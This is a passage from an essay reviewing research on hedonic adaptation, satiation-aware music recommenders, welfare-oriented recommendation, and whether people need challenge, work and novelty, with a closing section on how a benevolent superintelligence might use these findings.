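O'Brien takes this as evidence that the chopsticks worked by making people feel they were eating popcorn for the first time. The result also shows that people quickly got used to the chopsticks. Anyone who relied on this method would have to keep finding new ways to eat popcorn, which is hardly different from having to keep finding new pleasures.

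### Predicting and explaining feelings

Psychologists call predictions of one's own future feelings affective forecasts, and have found that people often overestimate how long their feelings will last. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found that young academics expected to be unhappy for years if their university refused them a permanent post. But academics who had been refused one in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received one.

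*Anticipating Adaptation to Products* (2008) finds that shoppers often fail to foresee that they will enjoy a product less over time. They have roughly correct beliefs about adaptation but don't think of them when choosing. When the researchers drew attention to how long shoppers would own a product, they did think of adaptation, and it influenced their choices.

People can also overestimate how much repetition will bore them. O'Brien's team stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum. Some rated their visit and predicted how much they would enjoy going through again immediately, while others went through again and rated the second visit. The second visit was more enjoyable than the first group had predicted. O'Brien suggests that when people imagine repeating something, they picture only what they noticed the first time, but when they repeat it they discover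 what they missed.

The museum result doesn't necessarily contradict the one about products, because the questions were different. Researchers asked museum visitors to think about repetition, which shoppers usually have no reason to do. What people repeat also matters, since an exhibit has many more details left to discover after one visit than a toaster does after one use. Museum visitors who enjoy a second tour might still be tired of the place by the tenth.

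*Explaining Away* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) offers a reason why feelings fade faster than people expect. In their model, people pay attention to an event that matters to them and that they don't yet understand, react to it emotionally, and then try to explain it. Once they have explained it, the event seems ordinary and even predictable, so they think about it less and feel less when they do. This process is so automatic that people don't account for it when predicting their feelings.

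Wilson, Gilbert and two colleagues tested part of this idea in 2005 by giving strangers a card with a dollar coin attached. Some cards seemed to explain who was giving the money and why, although they contained almost no extra information. A few minutes later, people with these cards were in a less positive mood than people whose cards did not seem to explain the gift.

The model predicts that explanation shortens both pleasure and distress, so it would help people recover from a loss. It also gives a planner an awkward incentive to leave improvements unexplained, because people might enjoy them for longer. But a dollar coin is a trivial gift, and someone who received free housing for no apparent reason might spend more time worrying about losing it than enjoying the mystery.

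### From minutes to years

Few researchers have repeated these experiments with new participants, and the original samples were mostly small. The chocolate experiment had 16 abstainers and 21 students in the uninstructed group. With groups that small, the true effect would have to be about 0.9 SD for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier mood. The researchers found a difference of about 0.5 SD. As with the smaller lottery studies, a significant result from so few people probably exaggerates the effect.

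FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a 2022 reanalysis of the original television data. One of the two results checked matched the published result. The other failed a strict test because the recalculated statistic was 2.45 instead of 2.43, which makes no practical difference. Because the reanalysis used the original data, it can't show whether commercials would have the same effect on new viewers.

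The record of similar research gives some reason to doubt these experiments. The blog Data Colada, which Nelson helps run, tried to repeat ten studies from the two journals that had published his work on interruptions, and most of the findings failed to replicate. In 2023 Dunigan Folk and Dunn searched for large, preregistered experiments on five popular ways to become happier, including gratitude. They concluded that some of the most common recommendations lack a strong scientific basis.

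Even if all the results are sound, most of them concern satiation rather than adaptation. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects several studies showing how fast enjoyment can drop. On 100-point scales, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between 10 and 60 seconds in, and their pleasure in a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Happiness with a marriage does not fall that quickly. Enjoyment of a song also recovers after a break, whereas a break from something people have come to rely on may feel like a loss.

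The experiment on kind acts lasted ten weeks and Sheldon and Lyubomirsky's survey lasted three months, but people take years to adapt to major events. The studies that cover longer periods are weaker. In one that Fritz and colleagues describe, 360 women rated their satisfaction with breast implants 6, 12 and 24 months after surgery, and their satisfaction did not decline. But satisfaction with an operation isn't the same as happiness, and the women may have adapted before the first rating. To find out whether variety or appreciation preserves the benefit of better housing, researchers would have to recruit people who have just moved, randomly assign them to seek variety or practice appreciation, and follow them for years.

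### A recommender that gives songs a rest

Music apps have to deal with satiation over minutes and days. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) designed a recommender for listeners who tire of a song and recover their interest while it isn't played. In computer science, a "bandit" is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

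Each song has a base appeal b and a satiation level s, which starts at 0. The listener's enjoyment of a play is:

enjoyment = b − λs

Here λ measures how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment. After each step the level changes as follows, where u is 1 if the app has just played the song and 0 if it hasn't:

next s = γ(s + u)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. Suppose b is 10, λ is 4 and γ is 0.5. The first play of a song gives 10 units of enjoyment. The song's satiation level then becomes 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so an immediate repeat gives 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. If the app plays something else first, the level halves to 0.25, and repeating the song then gives 10 − 4 × 0.25 = 9.

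The table compares four ways to fill six slots with songs that are equally good and equally tiring.

| Slot | A every time | A A A B B B | A B A B A B | A B C A B C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Total | 43.9 | 50.0 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

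Playing the same song twice, n slots apart, reduces the listener's enjoyment by λγⁿ units, and this loss shrinks quickly as the gap grows. The best schedule therefore keeps plays of the same song as far apart as possible. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the songs are alike in these respects, it is best to rotate through them in a fixed order. An app can do this without looking ahead or knowing λ and γ, because the song played least recently is always the most enjoyable one to play next.

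Picking the most enjoyable song at each step can fail to maximise total enjoyment if the songs differ in base appeal. Suppose an app has four slots to fill with a favourite whose base appeal is 10 and an ordinary song whose base appeal is 6.5. The favourite gives 10, 8 and then 7, so the app picks it for the first three slots. In the fourth slot both songs give 6.5, and the total is 31.5. If the app instead plays the ordinary song third, the listener loses half a unit in that slot, but the song interrupts adaptation, as the commercial break did in *Taxi*. The favourite then recovers to 8.5 in the fourth slot, and the total rises to 33.

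Finding the best schedule soon becomes impractical as the problem grows. With five items and 30 slots, it took a computer 1,610 seconds. Planning at most 15 slots at a time took less than two seconds per schedule, and the results were almost as good.

The app also has to learn how quickly a listener tires of each song. Liu and colleagues have it play each song many times in a row at the start and estimate λ and γ from the decline in enjoyment. This takes up more than 50 of the 400 plays. The method works in their simulations, but a real listener might close the app before the repeated plays end.

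The model treats satiation with one song as independent of satiation with others, although the researchers admit that someone tired of one restaurant's pizza probably doesn't want pizza from another. More importantly for lasting happiness, base appeal never changes, so enough rest always restores a pleasure fully. The model lacks the rising reference level found in economic models of adaptation, which would make even a favourite song that has been rested less satisfying after years of excellent music.

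### Changing tastes and too much novelty

In 2022 Curmei and colleagues tried to build adaptation itself into a recommender's picture of its users. They describe a person's tastes as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the content, and give each taste a fixed baseline:

next taste = taste + γ(baseline − taste)

Suppose someone's baseline interest in sport is 2, and an exciting tournament has raised it to 6. If γ is 0.1, a tenth of the gap closes at each step, so the interest falls to 5.6, then 5.24, and eventually back to 2. Tastes return to baseline here as happiness does on the hedonic treadmill, so no recommendation the app makes has a lasting effect.

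The researchers combine this drift with other psychological effects, including mere exposure, the tendency to like familiar things more. In one experiment they cite, each extra showing of a picture of a made-up product raised its rating by about 0.2 points out of 7. Familiarity can counteract boredom, and in a model with both effects, recommendations can change people's tastes even as those tastes drift back toward their baseline.

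Curmei and colleagues' assumption of a fixed baseline is questionable. They justify it partly with the 1978 lottery study, which they describe as finding that major events had negligible effects on happiness, although the accident victims in that study were much less happy than the controls. Their formula also describes what people like to watch rather than how happy they are. They present it as an illustration of a method and haven't tested it on a real recommender.

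Their warning about measurement is more useful. They simulated a recommender that steers a user's tastes in a circle by offering only content in the direction those tastes have just moved. It beat a standard method on both engagement (the average rating) and the diversity of what people consumed. A company that tracked only those two numbers would think the product had improved, even though it was manipulating its users.

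Variety can also become tiring. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) look for the point at which more unfamiliar content stops helping. They used records of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people and 19 million plays by 1,000 music listeners. They generated recommendation lists for these users with four methods, then compared how varied the lists were with how often they contained the item the user chose next. Beyond a certain point, more variety often didn't improve this match and sometimes worsened it. Users with short histories reached that point sooner.

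These results don't show that anyone got tired of novelty. The users had made their choices before the researchers generated the lists, so they never saw the recommendations. A more varied list contains fewer items of the kind a person usually picks, so it will often predict their next choice less well, even if they would have loved the alternatives. Short histories also give the software less to learn from and make each user's average less reliable. Because the researchers place a user's limit at the first level of variety that brings no improvement, random fluctuations alone could make users with short histories seem to tire early. Ayiku and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture what people experience.

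### Continued use and lasting satisfaction

Continued use is poor evidence of lasting satisfaction, although designers usually judge a recommender by it. In the song example, a listener whose enjoyment of a favourite has fallen from 10 to 6 will still choose it over a song worth 5.9, so the app records a play just as it did on the first day. In Baucells and Sarin's model of habit, people's desire for something can even grow as they enjoy it less.

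Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, distinguish what people choose from what benefits them. They define the value of an outing as the enjoyment it brings minus the time, money and effort of getting there. A popular restaurant across town can be a bad recommendation even if the user accepts it and likes the food. One of their rules allows a suggestion only if it is likely enough to leave the user better off than not going. Another allows it only if the user's expected regret is small compared with the best available alternative. If nothing passes, the software makes no suggestion.

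They tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days and used the last day to compare the results.

| Recommender | Average value of an outing | Worse off than without it | Better off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | – | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Filter for likely benefit (strictest version shown) | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Filter for low regret | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
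| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The standard recommender harmed nearly as many travellers as it helped, even though they were free to reject its suggestions. The regret filter closed slightly more than half the gap between the standard system and one with perfect knowledge of preferences. Even that system left more than a quarter of travellers worse off, partly because it didn't account for congestion.

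The percentages depend on assumptions about simulated users, so they are weak evidence of how many real users a recommender harms. The simulation also leaves out satiation and adaptation, so a traveller enjoys the fiftieth concert as much as the first. A recommender designed for lasting satisfaction would need to combine these filters with a model of how enjoyment fades, and to ask people how they felt afterwards instead of inferring it from their choices.

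An experiment with Facebook users provides direct evidence that use and well-being can diverge. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The typical user had asked for about $100 to do this, which suggests that they valued the service highly. Yet those who deactivated reported slightly higher well-being than those who didn't, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they used Facebook less even after the experiment ended.

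## Whether people need challenge and change

A planner who met all of people's practical needs would also take away many of the tasks that fill their days. Some psychologists would expect this to do harm, because they think people need challenge and new experiences as well as comfort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, makes challenge central to his fun theory, which asks what would make a very good future worth living in. If these views are right, people could be dissatisfied in excellent conditions without having adapted to them, because the conditions lack something they need. The remedy would be to supply what is missing rather than add more comfort.

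### Needs and preferences

Something is a psychological need if going without it does harm, if the harm appears across cultures and temperaments, and if other goods can't make up for it. The body's need for vitamin C meets similar conditions. Sailors who went without it for months got scurvy, whatever country they came from, and extra biscuits and rum didn't prevent it. Someone who never tastes chocolate, however, misses a pleasure but comes to no harm. The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary used conditions like these in 1995 to argue that people need close relationships.

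Many studies show only that people who have more of something are happier, which is true of plenty of things nobody needs. In 2020, Frank Martela and Richard Ryan found that people who felt they were doing good for others reported higher well-being, but that those who lacked this feeling were not more distressed once other needs were accounted for. Martela and Ryan therefore classed the feeling as something that improves people's lives, not as a need.

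The table applies the three conditions to the needs that researchers have proposed or that people commonly take for granted.

| Proposed need | Does going without it do harm? | Across cultures and temperaments? | Can other goods make up for it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Probably | Yes, in surveys | Apparently not | Probably a need |
| Hard challenges and flow | Little evidence | No, it depends on temperament | Probably | A preference |
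| Effort for its own sake | No good evidence | No | Yes | Not a need |
| Something worthwhile to do | Yes | Probably | Not money, at least | Probably a need |
| Paid work | Often | It depends on what others expect | Yes, for many retired people | Not a need in itself |
| Some variation in surroundings | Yes, in extreme cases | Probably | Probably not | A need that ordinary life easily meets |
| Frequent novelty or a psychologically rich life | Little evidence | No | Yes | A preference |

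### Flow and its critics

In the early 1970s the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players, surgeons and others about activities that absorbed them. He called the state they described flow. People in flow concentrate so fully that they lose track of time and stop thinking about themselves. Csikszentmihalyi believed flow arises when a task is about as hard as a person can manage. A harder task would make them anxious, and an easier one would bore them.

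In 1989 Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre published a study of 78 adult workers who carried pagers for a week. Whenever the pager went off, the workers rated how challenging their activity was and how much skill they had in it. The researchers counted a moment as flow if both ratings were above that person's average. By this measure, people were in flow more than half of the time at work but less than a fifth of the time in their leisure. They felt better in flow on most measures, yet they were keener on what they were doing during leisure than at work.

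Csikszentmihalyi took this as a sign that people misjudge what is good for them. The measure of flow is too broad to support that conclusion, because it compares each person only with themselves. A night watchman's most demanding moment might be checking a lock, and that would count as flow if he also felt more skilled than usual. Almost everyone would have some flow by this definition, so we can't learn from the study what happens to people who have none.

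The match between challenge and skill may also matter less than Csikszentmihalyi thought. Stefan Engeser and Falko Rheinberg found in 2008 that people could be in flow during easy activities if the activity was important to them. In 2014, Helga Løvoll and Joar Vittersø found little support in their own data for the idea that challenge should match skill. Johannes Keller and Herbert Bless found more support in an experiment with the video game Tetris. Players were more absorbed when the game adjusted its difficulty to their skill than when it was much too easy or too hard. But the effect was strongest in people who readily turn their intentions into action, so temperament seems to affect how much people benefit from a well-matched challenge.

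Csikszentmihalyi once tried to find out what happens when people go without flow. He asked a small group to spend two days avoiding everything they did for enjoyment, including daydreaming, doodling and chatting. They became tired, tense and irritable. However, they knew what the experiment was about, which could have influenced what they reported. They also gave up mostly small, undemanding pleasures, so the experiment supports letting people have such pleasures but provides little evidence about whether they need difficulty.

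### Competence

According to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), relatedness (closeness to other people) and competence (the feeling of being able to do what one sets out to do). People lack competence if their efforts keep failing or if their actions make no difference to anything.

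Researchers have tested this theory across cultures more thoroughly than they have tested flow. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues published a survey of 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those who felt competent reported higher well-being, and those who felt like failures reported more distress. Each of the theory's three needs was separately linked to these outcomes. The results were much the same for people who said they didn't particularly want to feel competent, as one would expect if competence is a need rather than a preference.

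In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener used the Gallup World Poll to study whether 60,865 people in 123 countries had their needs met, such as food, safety, company, respect and mastery. Mastery included having learned something the day before. Meeting these needs went with higher well-being in every part of the world, and each did so largely regardless of whether the others were met, so company and mastery don't seem to substitute for each other.

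These are surveys, so the cause could run the other way. Depression makes people feel useless, and cheerful people may overrate their abilities. Even so, competence meets the three conditions better than any other candidate here. But competence requires something more modest than challenge. A man who grows good tomatoes every summer can feel competent without finding it hard. A student who struggles all year with a course that is too difficult for her may feel less competent than before she started. A planner could therefore harm people by doing everything for them or by setting them tasks at which they usually fail.

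### Why people avoid effort and also value it

Economists and psychologists usually assume that effort makes a task less attractive. If two tasks offer the same reward, people and animals mostly choose the easier one. In *The Effort Paradox* (2018), Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola point out that effort can also make things more valuable. Mountaineers climb peaks where the only reward at the top is the view, and people often prize something more because they worked for it.

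A well-known example is the IKEA effect, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described in 2012. In one experiment, people who had assembled a plain storage box offered an average of $0.78 to keep it, while people who got the same box ready-made offered $0.48. Effort alone didn't produce this difference, because in other experiments it disappeared when people failed to finish the job or took apart what they had built.

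Inzlicht and his colleagues suggest several reasons why effort might add value. People may infer from their hard work that the result must be worth having. They may also learn to associate effort with the rewards that usually follow it, until effort itself becomes slightly rewarding. Neither explanation makes effort a need, since both suggest that people care about it because of what it normally leads to.

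People mostly dislike effort while they are making it. In 2024, Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld pooled 170 studies of mental effort and found that the more effort a task took, the more unpleasant people found it. This held across many groups and kinds of task, though the link was somewhat weaker in Asian countries than in Europe and North America. Chess players may enjoy thinking hard, but they have chosen the game and can stop when they want, whereas researchers set most of the tasks in these studies. The finding still makes it hard to argue that people suffer from a shortage of effort as such.

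### Idleness and too much free time

Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang argued in 2010 that people dislike being idle but want a reason to be busy. They asked 98 students to hand in a questionnaire and then wait for the next one. The students could hand it in nearby and spend about 15 minutes with nothing to do, or walk to a more distant spot and back, and they got a piece of chocolate at either place. When both places offered the same kind, 32 per cent chose the walk. When one offered milk chocolate and the other dark, 59 per cent did, although students as a whole had no reason to prefer the chocolate at the distant spot.

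The students who walked felt happier afterwards than those who sat and waited. When people had no choice, those who had to be busy were also happier than those who had to be idle. But walking across a campus on a pleasant errand is a very mild activity, so the experiment supports a need for something to do over a quarter of an hour, not a need for struggle.

In 2021, Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield used surveys of 35,375 Americans to study longer periods of free time. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day. In one of the two surveys it began to decline after about five hours, while in the other, which covered people with jobs, it levelled off. People with seven free hours a day may be ill, lonely or out of work, which could easily explain the decline.

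To get round this problem, the researchers asked other people to imagine having different amounts of free time every day for at least six months. People expected to feel worse with seven hours than with three and a half, mainly because they would feel unproductive. The difference disappeared when they imagined spending the time on hobbies or exercise instead of television. People predict their feelings badly, so this is weak evidence about what a life of leisure would be like. It does show that Americans associate idleness with failing to be productive, an attitude that might not survive in a society where nobody had to be productive.

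### Life without necessary work

People who lose their jobs have far more free time than anyone in these experiments, and the panel surveys found that many stay dissatisfied for as long as they are unemployed. In 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the most famous study of unemployed people's lives. They studied Marienthal, an Austrian factory town whose one big employer had closed in the Great Depression.

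People had plenty of time to read and take part in clubs, but loans from the town library fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free. Men dawdled in the street and could hardly account for how they had spent the day. Women's days stayed more structured because they still had households to run. But the town was also desperately poor. The families who had stayed hopeful had nearly twice as much income per person as those who had given up, so hunger and worry may have caused much of the decline.

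Jahoda later argued that a job provides several things besides pay. PsyPost's *New research uncovers the psychology burden of being unemployed* (2019) lists them as structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, status, activity, a shared purpose and the chance to feel competent. To find out whether people need these things, researchers have to separate their effects from those of pay.

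*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a programme that, from 2020 to 2024, guaranteed a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. The researchers matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. Those already in work reported more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose and recognition than those still waiting. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

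In later years participants were still doing better than similar unemployed people in other towns, and the difference had shrunk very little. Such lasting gains are unusual in research on adaptation. They may have lasted because a job supplies something new each day instead of a single improvement. But participants also earned more than before, so Kasy and Lehner can't say how much of the benefit came from the work. The programme also took care to fit each job to the person. Participants restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly neighbours and planned a cycle path. Jobs chosen with less care, such as packing boxes at night, might not have helped them as much.

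An experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh separated the effects of work from those of money. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people to get paid work, the same amount of cash without work, or neither. Paid work improved psychological well-being far more than cash alone did. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues report that cash alone brought no improvement, even though each weekly payment was more than double what people had in savings. About two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

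This is the best evidence that money can't replace what work provides, but it doesn't show that only work can provide it. The refugees could not legally take formal jobs and had little to do in the camp, so a school or a football league might also have helped. The benefits were concentrated among men, who may have felt more pressure to earn a living.

German data suggest that such expectations explain a good deal. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) followed unemployed people into retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but their life satisfaction rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (Marginal Revolution, *What happens when the unemployed retire?*, 2014). People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*,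 retirement made the unemployed as satisfied as they had been before they last lost their jobs.

Hetschko and colleagues explain this by social norms. People expect a healthy adult of 50 to work, but not a pensioner. The rise was larger for men, who are probably under more pressure to have a job. Retirement also ends the search for work and the rejections that go with it, which could explain part of the gain. Either way, a lack of work can't be the whole reason unemployed people are dissatisfied, because they feel better when they retire, even though they still aren't working.

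### Whether abundance threatens meaning

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, thinks a rich society without jobs would have more trouble with meaning than with money. Frey (2026) argues that a government can redistribute income but can't easily redistribute the structure, belonging and status that work provides. He adds that meaning comes from working towards a chosen goal and seldom from comfort, and that AI companions could take the effort out of relationships. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) warns that people in this debate use the word "meaning" inconsistently, and may be referring to a sense of purpose, self-fulfilment or a direction in life.

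Frey says that joblessness harms mental health even when people's incomes are fully replaced. The refugee experiment is consistent with this, but Schneider, Harknett and Gailliot (2024), in *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion*, found otherwise. They surveyed more than 15,000 American shop and restaurant workers in 2020, when the government had made unemployment benefits unusually generous. Losing a job generally damaged people's health and well-being, but those whose benefits fully replaced their wages were no worse off than people who had kept their jobs.

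The pandemic made unemployment look better in this comparison than it usually would, because people still at work risked infection and dealt with angry customers. Losing a job was also less shameful when many others had lost theirs, and people could expect the crisis to pass. Schneider and colleagues also describe a Canadian study in which some people laid off in the first weeks of the pandemic saw it as a forced holiday, though their advantage over people still at work had gone by May. British and Swedish studies found that permanent job loss harmed mental health while temporary furloughs did not. So replacing people's income seems to be enough in some circumstances, particularly when they haven't lost their place in society.

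Frey supports his claim that meaning doesn't follow income by citing Betsey Stevenson, one of the economists who challenged the Easterlin paradox. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson uses Gallup data from 132 countries to show that people in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries are more likely to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning. She cites earlier research by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener in which the difference in meaning disappeared once they accounted for how religious people were.

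These figures support Frey's point that income doesn't buy meaning. But they don't compare people with and without work, so they can't show that losing work would destroy meaning. Stevenson draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026), she said in a talk that most American workers don't get their meaning from work and that connections with other people matter more. Her data can't establish that either, because a country's income doesn't measure how much its people work.

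Other evidence in Stevenson's paper is closer to the question. In a Japanese government survey, people with a strong sense of *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, took part more often in volunteering and community activities, while income made much less difference. Lower-income American workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired. On the other hand, Stevenson describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners made much of the work of mid-century American housewives unnecessary. Standards of cleanliness rose to fill the time, and mothers in 1965 still did 32 hours of housework a week, but many felt that their work no longer had much point. It took decades for them to find new purposes in education, public life and paid jobs.

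Frey's example of Sweden doesn't help his case much. He mentions that younger Swedes find less meaning in life than older ones. Since far more of the older ones have retired, a lack of work is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Monotony and boredom

In the 1950s psychologists at McGill University paid male students a generous $20 a day to lie on a bed and do nothing, getting up only to eat and use the toilet. The students wore translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs, and heard only a steady hum. Most gave up within two or three days. They had trouble concentrating, became irritable, and many began to see things that weren't there. One student asked 15 to 20 times in 30 hours to hear a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol.

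Part of this reaction came from what the students expected. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people in an ordinary room with a desk and a window, but had them sign a frightening release form and showed them a button to press if they couldn't stand it. They developed some of the same symptoms within four hours. People also pay to float in dark, silent tanks for an hour, and many find it relaxing. Lasting, extreme monotony probably does harm, but a short spell that people choose can be pleasant.

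In 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with only their thoughts. In one of their studies, 42 people had already felt a mild electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left them alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. Twelve of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once.

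Newspapers took this to mean that people can't bear their own company. Kieran Fox and colleagues replied that the participants had, on average, found thinking neither very pleasant nor very unpleasant. Some may have pressed the button out of curiosity. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues later tested 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, people preferred an ordinary activity such as reading to sitting and thinking, though the size of the difference varied. This preference for having something to do fits with Hsee's results.

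Boredom is the feeling of wanting to do something satisfying and being unable to. It is less common than these experiments might suggest. In a 2017 study by Alycia Chin and colleagues, nearly 4,000 American adults recorded their feelings every half hour for a week or more. Although 63 per cent were bored at some point, boredom appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of the reports.

Erin Westgate and Wilson argued in 2018 that people become bored when they can't keep their attention on what they are doing or when it seems pointless. A task can fail to hold their attention because it is too easy or too hard. Making life more difficult is therefore only one of several ways a planner can relieve boredom. For example, the monotonous job of sorting medicines may not bore someone who knows a hospital is waiting for the medicines.

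### Novelty and the psychologically rich life

Some researchers want to add novelty to the three needs in self-determination theory. In 2016 David González-Cutre and colleagues found that Spaniards who felt they often did new things were more satisfied with their lives, even after accounting for how well the three needs were met. To show that novelty is a need, they would also have to show that people suffer without it. In 2020 Ryan and two colleagues treated novelty as a candidate need that required more evidence.

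Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate make a more cautious claim in *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022). They argue that a psychologically rich life, one full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world, is good in a different way from a happy or meaningful one. It can include unpleasant experiences, such as a difficult year abroad. In one study, students who had spent a term abroad returned with higher scores for psychological richness, but they were no happier and found no more meaning in life than students who had stayed at home.

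Most people wouldn't choose a psychologically rich life over a happy or meaningful one. When Oishi and his colleagues asked people in nine countries to pick one of the three, between 7 and 17 per cent picked the psychologically rich life, and in most countries a majority picked the happy one. Some others seem to miss it in hindsight. Asked about their greatest regret, 28 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Koreans thought that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer. Oishi and Westgate also find that the idea appeals most to people who are curious and open to new experiences. This pattern fits a preference rather than a need, though a planner may still have good reason to respect it.

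Many people are content with little novelty. Samantha Heintzelman and Laura King reported in 2019 that people who like routines find more meaning in life. When they questioned students several times a day, the students also felt that life had more meaning when they were doing what they usually did at that time of day. Routine may help people make sense of their days. Variety can slow the fading of a pleasure, as it did in the experiments on kind acts, but a varied life isn't necessarily better in every respect.

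Age also makes a difference. Amit Bhattacharjee and Cassie Mogilner found in 2014 that younger people got more happiness from extraordinary experiences, such as travel, than from ordinary ones. For people who felt they had little time left, ordinary pleasures such as a good cup of coffee or an evening with the family brought nearly as much happiness as extraordinary ones. The Financial Times' *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness* points out that older people, who have often retired, are the happiest age group in many wealthier countries. Other advantages may contribute to this, as may earlier deaths among the unhappiest people, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general need for challenge and change.

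Evidence from small communities far from modern cities supports the same conclusion. In a study published in 2024, Eric Galbraith and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people in 19 indigenous and local communities around the world. Most had very little money, but the average life rating across the survey was 6.8 out of 10, and four communities averaged more than 8, which matches the scores of the happiest rich countries. People in different cultures may use the scale differently, so the exact ranking means little. It would still be surprising if people who rated their lives so highly lacked something they needed.

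People in these communities have little paid entertainment and rarely travel abroad, but many of them farm, fish or herd animals, and other people depend on their work. Their satisfaction is a reason to doubt that people need constant novelty, though it is not evidence that people would be content with nothing useful to do.

### Difficulty that people choose and difficulty they don't

Most of the evidence in favour of difficulty comes from people who chose it, such as Csikszentmihalyi's climbers and chess players and Inzlicht's mountaineers. Their situation is like that of marathon runners, who pick the goal, prepare for it and can stop, unlike refugees who have to walk the same distance.

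There is some evidence that hardships people didn't choose can also do them good. Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Cohen Silver questioned 2,398 Americans over several years about bad events in their lives, such as bereavement, serious illness and violence. People who had been through a few of these events were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives than either those who had been through many or those who reported none. The researchers suggested in 2010 that moderate adversity teaches people to cope.

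The study can't show that adversity caused the slight advantage it found among people with a few misfortunes. Very few people reach middle age without a loss, and those who report none may have forgotten some, or may have lived unusually isolated lives with fewer people to lose. Learning to cope is also most useful to people who will face more trouble later, so it would be less useful in a world with much less illness and violence. The slight advantage is a poor reason to leave misfortunes in place, given the lasting harm that the panel surveys found after disability and unemployment.

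People also create difficulties for themselves when life doesn't supply enough. Frey points out that people kept playing chess after computers surpassed them, and that they still run, cook and build furniture. He doubts that this will work for people whose sense of purpose came from being needed, since they never did jobs like accountancy as a game. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, draws on the philosopher John Danaher to make the worry more precise. If machines do everything that matters, people may no longer affect the world or have anything of value to contribute to others.

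A hobby can make someone feel competent, but people may also need others to depend on their work. Retired people are the closest test of this, and many of them live well without being economically necessary. However, their neighbours regard them as having done their share, and their families often still rely on them for help and advice. Nobody has yet studied a whole community of healthy adults with secure incomes whose work no one has ever needed.

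## What the findings imply for a superintelligence that improves people's lives

A well-meaning superintelligence told to make people lastingly happy by improving their conditions could draw on all the research on adaptation. It could give everybody one large improvement, remove the worst harms, spread good things over time, arrange variety and challenge, or change people's brains so that pleasures fade less. The research helps judge each strategy, but nobody in the studies received anything like what such a machine could offer.

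### One large improvement

Suppose a superintelligence gives every household a good home, medical care and a comfortable income on the same day. Some of the gain in satisfaction would probably last, contrary to the treadmill theory, since Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives after a decade. But the TECHO families' gain shrank by more than half in eight months, so the superintelligence couldn't know beforehand how much would last.

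A superintelligence should probably provide good things without delay, even if people adapt to them. In the simple model of a moving reference level, delay is worthwhile only if less than about 30 per cent of the first year's feeling is permanent. The model also counts only feelings, so it leaves out the fact that a family waiting five years for a dry house spends five winters in a damp one, however they feel about the new house later.

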